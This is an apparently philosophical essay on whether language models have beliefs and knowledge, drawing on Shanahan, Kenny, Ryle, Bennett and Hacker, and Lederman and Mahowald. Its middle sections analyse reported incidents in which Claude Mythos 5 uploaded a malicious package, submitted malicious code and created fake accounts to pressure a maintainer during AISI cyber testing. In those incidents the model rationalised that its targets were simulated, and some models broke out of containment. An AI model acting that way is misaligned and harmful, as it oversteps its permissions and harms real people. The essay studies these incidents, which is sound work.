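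Even if Fenoglio is right about standing, it doesn't follow that language models have no beliefs. A dog that digs where it buried a bone seems to believe that the bone is there, though nobody asks it for reasons. Brandom would say that the dog lacks beliefs in the full sense, which fits his theory but is hard to accept as a description of how we use the word. Rudolfo, the alien tax lawyer, presumably had some beliefs before he left his spacecraft and met anyone who could hold him to them. Fenoglio's argument is a good reason not to blame a chatbot for its errors, but to conclude that it has no opinions, he also needs the premise that an opinion is a kind of social standing.

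### Systems that can go and look

The computer scientist Murray Shanahan shares Fenoglio's interest in Wittgenstein but draws a less absolute conclusion. In an earlier paper he wrote that a bare language model "does not really know anything", and many readers took him to mean that no system built on one could have beliefs. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) explains that he was giving advice about words, and meant that it is not always appropriate to describe a model as we would describe a person who produced the same sentence.

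Shanahan uses "bare model" to mean only the part of a system that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next word. It does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system. He is willing to say that the bare model encodes knowledge, but finds it misleading to say that something completely passive has beliefs.

A chatbot at least does something, and Shanahan sees no harm in remarking casually that ChatGPT thinks you wrote a certain paper. But a simple chatbot can't check whether a pot on the other side of the room is full of water. He thinks the word "belief" fits best in cases like this, where someone looks, finds something out, and then acts and speaks differently. He thinks we need less and less caution in using the word as designers add images, web searches, the ability to run programs and finally a body.

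His account therefore combines conduct with part of the view based on social standing. Like Fenoglio, he cares about how a word fits into human life, but he thinks a system's abilities can bring it closer to the cases where the word is ordinarily used.

The agents of 2026 have gone a long way in this direction. They search the web, run code, and change their plans when something fails. During tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), agents reached real organisations over the internet. Most agents have no body, so they still could not look into the pot, but they can check whether a web page exists or a program runs.

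Shanahan's scene also requires the agent to act on what it finds, and AI systems have a mixed record of doing so. Anthropic investigated several incidents in which its Claude models took harmful actions online. In one, Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software. Across the incidents, the models tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that they were on the real internet. They were able to find out where they were but often did not use that ability properly. However, people also ignore what they see, and we still say that they have beliefs.

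### What did Mythos 5 believe?

One of AISI's tests shows why the choice between these views matters. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the testers asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data (a "flag") from a simulated network. They had switched off its cyber safeguards and deliberately left it connected to the internet. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations.

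UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the most serious case. The model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted. Willison (2026) quotes the institute's technical report, which counted 19 cases of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts at two challenges.

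Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes testers who at first did not know to what extent an AI agent "believed it was in a fictional test scenario". A discursive psychologist would notice that ascribing this belief to the agent would also excuse its conduct.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then ran the model in simulated copies of the test. It often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results.

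An interpretationist has at least three interpretations to choose from:

- The model believed that the people were simulated, and would have left them alone if it had thought they were real.
- It believed that they were real, or might well be, but gave more weight to getting the flag.
- It had no settled belief, and treated them as simulated when it was attacking and as real when it was answering questions.

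If the first interpretation is right, the model will hold back when it thinks real people would be harmed. But it often attacked in situations where, when asked, it said real people would be harmed. Perhaps it judged differently while attacking, but in that case it had no settled belief.

The second interpretation explains these attacks. A system can say that an action is harmful and do it anyway without contradiction, just as a driver can know that reading messages at the wheel is dangerous and still do it. Chisholm's point against Ryle applies here, because what a belief leads a system to do also depends on its goals. The interpretation explains less clearly why the model kept arguing that its targets were simulated. People find bad reasons for what they have already decided to do, but these results don't show that the model was doing the same.

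The third interpretation fits everything, partly because it predicts so little. Schwitzgebel would probably say the same, as he does about Geraldine and her son. The interpretation also fits Goldstein and Levinstein's worry that language models may not behave consistently enough to reveal definite beliefs and desires.

The evidence counts against the first interpretation as a general explanation, and the second seems to best explain the situations in which the model both attacked and acknowledged the harm. Either could still be right about the original attack in July, since a tendency across many runs may not hold in each of them. The choice matters by McCarthy's test of usefulness, because testers could prevent attacks under the first interpretation by giving the model better evidence about who was real, while under the second its developers would have to change what it gives weight to.

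Block's machine could have produced the same attack and the same answers by looking them up in a table. On pure interpretationism, whatever we conclude about Mythos 5 would also be true of that machine. On the supplemented version, the machine would have believed nothing, and we would blame whoever wrote the table.

Grzankowski and colleagues would begin by taking the model's answers about harm at face value, then ask whether its conduct gives us a reason to stop. It gives us some reason, because if the model understood that real people would be harmed, we might expect its actions to reflect this as well as its words. But the pull of the task could have prevented that, as it does with the driver. On Shevlin's roleplay view, the model was playing a hacker in a story, and the hacker had the beliefs. This does not help the maintainer, whose project was real. Shevlin's own view lets us say that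 the model's state resembled a belief in some respects, since the model could answer correctly when asked, but not in others, since the answer did not restrain it.

Shanahan would advise using the word "believed" with less hesitation than for a chatbot, because the model was acting in the world, and then describing exactly where the comparison with a person fails. The model could have found out that the maintainer was real, and a person who had found this out and said so would normally stop.

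Brandom's scorekeeper would treat anyone who claims "these people are simulated" as committed to the view that there is nobody for the attack to hurt. The model was not entitled to the claim because its reasons were bad, and its answers about harm conflicted with the claim. A human tester who said both things would have to give one of them up, but nobody was in a position to make the model do so, and it lost nothing by contradicting itself.

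In Fenoglio's view, asking what Mythos 5 believed presupposes something false. He discusses another incident from July 2026, in which models found an unforeseen route to a benchmark goal and broke out of the area meant to contain them. He calls this "unsupervised execution, not autonomy", because people had set the goal and the permissions, and people answered for the result. The same is true of the Mythos 5 case, where UK AISI declared a security incident, contained it within about an hour of discovering it, and published a report.

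He is right about who was answerable. But a system that stops attacking when it gets evidence that its targets are real differs from one that keeps attacking, and testers need to know which they have, whatever they call it. Fenoglio could describe this as a difference between two engineering failures, but his description would have to make the same predictions as the interpretationist's and would leave out only the word "believes".

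Without waiting for this dispute to be settled, Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence that a model does not reliably act as intended, even if its reasoning includes a remark that the situation may be simulated.

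## Holding information and knowing something

A field guide contains knowledge about birds, but nobody would say that it contains beliefs about them. People talk about machines in a similar way. The Americans whom Chen and colleagues surveyed were more willing to say that language models know things than that they hold beliefs. On the traditional analysis of knowledge, however, a model that knows that Paris is the capital of France must also believe it.

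Hofweber and colleagues think it is too quick to infer that language models have beliefs from the fact that people learn from them, because people can also learn from objects that know nothing. A reader can learn about the world from a dictionary, and a walker can tell from tracks in the snow which animals have passed. The dictionary and the snow carry information, but they don't know anything. So learning a lot from a language model does not show that the model knows what people learn from it.

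### Abilities and their vehicles

A railway timetable contains the departure time of every train but does not know when any of them leaves. Unlike the timetable, a passenger who knows that the last train leaves at 11.40 can leave a party in time to catch it, tell a stranger who asks, and see that a poster advertising a midnight service must be wrong.

Kenny treats knowledge as a kind of ability, which would explain the difference. He separates an ability from three things that people confuse with it, and uses a car's ability to slow down as an example:

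- the possessor is whatever has the ability, in this case the car;
- the vehicle is the part that makes the ability possible, in this case the brake mechanism;
- the exercise is what happens when the possessor uses the ability, as when the car slows down at a junction.

The human being possesses the knowledge, and the brain with the rest of the nervous system is its vehicle. Knowledge is different from its exercise, since someone may know the hymn "Adeste Fideles" for years without ever singing it. Kenny thinks it is equally wrong to identify the knowledge with its vehicle. A brake has a size and a place, but the ability to slow down has neither. Recording a song changes a tape, but the change is not a memory, and playing the tape is not remembering.

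The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that people can keep their knowledge while losing the ability to use it. A brain injury might stop a woman who speaks English from speaking it, understanding it or even thinking in it, but leave the structures that underlie her English undamaged. When the effects wear off, she would speak it again without lessons. Chomsky thinks she knew English all along but for a time lacked the ability to use it. Kenny replied that she kept the ability and was only unable to exercise it.

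Chomsky called this a new sense of "ability", invented to save the theory. But Tsohatzidis (2020), in *Grammars as objects of knowledge*, points out that we need the distinction anyway. A footballer can't play while asleep, yet nobody thinks he loses his skill every night and regains it every morning.

This is a good defence, but it makes the vehicle more important than Kenny suggests. While the woman is ill, we say she still has the ability because her brain has kept the structures that will let her speak again. Similarly, a language model's weights are the vehicle of whatever abilities the model has. An idle computer that is ready to run the model is like the sleeping footballer. Weights stored on a disk in a drawer are more like a brake on a workbench, which cannot slow anything down until somebody puts it in a car.

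### What the ability is an ability to do

A parrot that can say "11.40" has an ability too, so the account has to specify what someone who knows a fact is able to do. Longworth (2025), in *Knowledge as a Capacity*, examines an answer he finds in Ryle, on which knowing a fact is an ability to do, think or feel all sorts of things in the light of that fact, rather than an ability to do one particular thing.

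An example from the philosopher Jennifer Hornsby shows how acting in the light of a fact separates knowledge from belief. Edmund's friend wants to keep him away from the middle of a pond, so he tells Edmund that the ice there is thin, though he has no idea whether it is. Edmund believes him and skates near the edge. By coincidence, the ice in the middle really is thin. Edmund keeps to the edge because he believes this, and his belief is true, but he is not acting in the light of the fact, since he would have done the same if the ice had been thick.

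Ryle also noted that we often say "can tell" instead of "know". A child can tell the time if she regularly gives the time the clock shows, wherever the hands are. If she always says "three o'clock", she will be right twice a day but can't tell the time.

Longworth compares Ryle with John Cook Wilson, an earlier Oxford philosopher. Cook Wilson also thought lasting knowledge was a capacity, but for him it was a capacity to be consciously aware of what one knows. Longworth argues that Ryle gave no reason to prefer his own version. The choice matters a great deal for machines, because if Cook Wilson was right, a system that could never be conscious would know nothing, however well it used its information. Ryle's version leaves the question of consciousness open.

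### Brains, books and tree trunks

Neuroscientists often say that the brain knows things or contains knowledge. One of them, J. Z. Young, wrote that the brain contains knowledge just as books and computers do. The neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker reject both ways of talking. Hacker holds in *Of knowledge and of knowing that someone is in pain* that knowledge is closer to an ability than to a mental state. Bennett and Hacker (2006) use this idea against Young in *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle*.

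Knowing something lets an animal respond to its surroundings in ways it otherwise could not. The animal does the responding, so the animal is what knows. Bennett and Hacker accuse neuroscientists of a "mereological fallacy", which means ascribing to a part what can sensibly be ascribed only to the whole. For example, an aeroplane needs its engines to fly, but the engines themselves do not fly.

They also deny that the brain contains information as a book does. A book contains information because writers and readers share a language. A code likewise requires people who agree on its conventions, and nobody has agreed on any conventions for brain cells. A scientist may be able to work out facts from the state of a brain, as she can work out a tree's age from its rings, but neither the brain nor the tree contains a written record of those facts.

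The point about conventions proves less than they want. Geneticists speak of a genetic code, though it doesn't depend on any agreement, and the phrase misleads hardly anyone. The comparison with the tree also overlooks how information is used. A tree doesn't use its rings to find out how old it is, but some state of Inga's brain helps her find the museum, and she would go to the wrong street if that state were different. That state could be an inner representation even if it is nothing like a sentence in a book.

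Critics of the mereological argument complain that it is dogmatic to reserve mental words for whole persons. Keil, in *Homunkulismus in den Kognitionswissenschaften*, thinks this complaint is partly justified and that the argument should rest on a regress instead. If we explain how Inga knows the address by saying that her brain knows it, we still have to explain how her brain knows it. This version is more convincing. It rules out explanations that give the brain the ability they are supposed to explain, but allows other explanations in terms of brain states.

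None of this directly rules out a computer knowing something, because a computer can be a whole system rather than part of one. Bennett and Hacker say that ascribing mental states to computers is a different mistake. We store information in a computer as we do in a filing cabinet, but a filing cabinet does not remember what is in it. A slide rule gives the result of a multiplication, but nobody thinks that it calculates, since calculating requires a grasp of concepts and rules. They conclude that computers cannot calculate.

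The comparison describes a slide rule correctly, but it gives no reason to think that every possible computer is like one. Bennett and Hacker are also more generous to children, allowing that a small girl who says "Daddy is a doctor", and points to his office when asked where the doctor is, believes in an attenuated sense that her father is a doctor. She meets some of the usual criteria for belief but not others. A system that answers questions and acts on the answers also meets some of them, so their method allows a similar conclusion about it.

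### No culture in the library

Reddy reached a similar conclusion about books through a different argument, which McCarty (2006) quotes at length in *problematic metaphors*. Reddy starts from the sentence "You'll find better ideas than that in the library." We think of ideas as being in words, and the words are on pages in books in the library, so we conclude that the ideas are in the library too.

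According to the toolmakers paradigm, in which everyone has to build thoughts from their own materials, libraries hold only marks, bumps and magnetised particles, not ideas. A reader may be able to use these as instructions for assembling thoughts like those of people who died long ago. But the dead lived in a different world and used words slightly differently, so the reader needs skill with language and a large stock of thoughts and feelings. Reddy feared that a society that thinks its culture is safely stored will stop training people to rebuild it, and will lose culture even as its recordings accumulate.

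Reddy gave no evidence that this had happened, but the history of Egyptian hieroglyphs supports his main point. For well over a thousand years nobody could read the inscriptions, so nobody learned anything from them about the kings they described. The same history also shows that Reddy understated what marks preserve. Scholars who learned to read hieroglyphs in the nineteenth century could find out the names of forgotten kings, which they could not have recovered from a blank wall, however skilled they were. It is therefore reasonable to say "The library contains the king's name", as long as we remember that it takes a reader to find it out.

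A language model's weights could be added to Reddy's list of things in libraries, since they are numbers that a disk can store as magnetised particles. The model's answers are also marks, which the person who asked has to interpret. But unlike a book, a running model takes in one set of marks and produces a fitting set in response, so it might be doing some of the reader's work.

### The case of Marion Starlight

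Lederman and Mahowald ask whether a language model is more like a library or a librarian. They use "bibliotechnism" for the view that it is like a library, a tool that passes on what people have written and has no beliefs or intentions of its own. The psychologist Alison Gopnik had proposed a view of this kind.

Lederman and Mahowald argue that bibliotechnism, the view that language models are like libraries, can be true even though the models often write sentences that nobody has written before. They imagine a program that replaces each name in a sentence with another name from its data. It might turn "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Barack Obama was born in 1564". The new sentence is false but meaningful, because its words and structure both come from human writing. A program that strung words together at random might also produce a sensible sentence, but only by accident. Language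 models produce intelligible text reliably because they learned from intelligible text, and they would presumably write gibberish if trained on gibberish.

It is harder to explain how a newly invented name refers to someone. Lederman and Mahowald asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to choose a historical person, invent an unrelated name for that person, and give true facts without revealing who it was. GPT-4 wrote that "Marion Starlight" was born in the eighteenth century, played a critical part in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but probably nobody had called him that before, so the name can't have inherited its reference from earlier uses.

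A bibliotechnist could look for human intentions elsewhere, and Lederman and Mahowald consider four places:

- the people who rated the model's answers during training, though models that never had such training also seem to write meaningful text;
- the designers, though it would be odd if the same model's words had a meaning when one team built it as a chatbot and none when another team built it to measure probabilities;
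- the user, though a random program might have produced the same request by chance, and the name would still seem to refer to Robespierre;
- the reader, though a reader can also make sense of words that the wind has written in sand.

They think the appeal to readers is the most promising of these. But interpretationists can again say that the model intended the name to stand for Robespierre, a simpler explanation that would also predict how the model answers further questions about Starlight.

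The evidence for this is limited, since it comes from one conversation and a historian could have identified Robespierre from the description even if the model had left the name blank. Lederman and Mahowald also propose a harder test, in which a model draws a new picture out of typed characters, names its parts and then describes it using those names. They assume that models would pass, and they ask what would follow. A good test of the Starlight case would be to ask the model later where Starlight was born, or what Starlight thought of the king, and check whether the answers still fit Robespierre.

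If they do, the case bears on knowledge as well as reference. The model would be using facts about Robespierre under a name that no book connects with them, which a librarian can do but a library can't. Producing meaningful text is not enough for knowledge, as Lederman and Mahowald emphasise, because a photocopier that starts by accident also produces meaningful text and knows nothing about what it copies.

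### Facts in the weights

People who work with language models often say that facts are "stored in the weights". One way to test this is to look for the weights behind a single fact and change them. Suppose a researcher alters a few weights, and a model that used to name Canberra as the capital of Australia now names Sydney. This shows that those weights affect the answer, but not that they contained the fact. Cutting a cable may disable a car's brakes, but the cable could not have stopped the car by itself. The new weights might also override a fact that the model still holds elsewhere.

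Changing a model's answer may not change much else. When Slocum and colleagues edited false facts directly into a model's weights, the changes did not usually carry over to practical tasks. In Kenny's terms, changing the vehicle gave the model little ability to use the new facts. Training on invented documents gave it more of that ability, but this method changes the whole network and gives no reason to think that each fact has its own location in it.

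Even a perfect edit would show only that a researcher can control the output. Suppose a machine at a station announces the time of the next train whenever someone presses a button. An engineer can change the entry for the 11.40 to 11.50, and the machine will announce the new time. It reliably stores and retrieves the fact but can't act on it in any other way, so on Kenny's account it doesn't know when the train leaves. Reddy wouldn't accept that it knows this either, because it produces sounds that a passenger still has to understand.

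### Using the timetable

Agents built on language models can act on the information they retrieve. Suppose one is arranging a meeting in another city and reads that the last train home leaves at 11.40. It books a dinner that ends by eleven, orders a taxi to the station, and tells a guest who wants to stay until midnight that she will need a hotel. When the railway cancels the train, the agent moves the dinner to an earlier time. It has used one fact for several purposes, including some that nobody mentioned when assigning the task. The passenger has this kind of ability, unlike the timetable.

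An ordinary journey planner can work out from departure times that a train arriving at 9.20 is too late for a connection at 9.15, so it would be arbitrary to say that it has no ability to use them. But it can use the times only to find routes, and could not work out, for example, that a traveller will be late for dinner. If knowing a fact is being able to do all sorts of things in the light of it, a system can come closer to knowing the fact as it becomes able to use it in more ways, but there is no exact number of uses at which it starts to know.

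Fluent errors are a more serious problem for the claim that such systems know things. The chatbot that misinformed an Air Canada passenger about bereavement fares did so in intelligible prose. Lederman and Mahowald note that "Shakespeare was born in 2023" is also intelligible. A model can therefore be very good at writing intelligible sentences and much worse at writing true ones, and good prose is evidence only of the first ability.

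An error about one fact does not show that a system knows nothing else. A student may know the date of the Battle of Hastings and confidently give the wrong year for Waterloo. It is more worrying if the system sounds equally sure whether or not it has any information, because its true answers might then be like what Edmund's friend said about the ice. We could ask it when a certain poet was born, then ask the same about a poet we have made up. If it gives a date for both, we have less reason to think it can tell when the real poet was born, even if it gets that date right.

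Failing to act on a fact is different from getting it wrong. Ryle said that a skater who knows the ice is thin will keep to the edge if he also *cares* whether it is thin. Claude Mythos 5 may therefore have known about the harm to real people even when it attacked, or it may only have been able to state the fact when asked. Its answers to direct questions can't settle which, because they show only that it can state the fact.

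The ability account therefore separates an agent from a timetable, but only for facts that the agent can use and gets right for the right reasons. The agent may know when the last train leaves but not what a bereavement fare costs. Kenny might still object that only a human being can possess such intellectual abilities, and Cook Wilson would ask whether the agent is ever conscious of the time of the train. Neither objection changes the fact that the agent can use the departure time to get the guests home, which the timetable cannot do.
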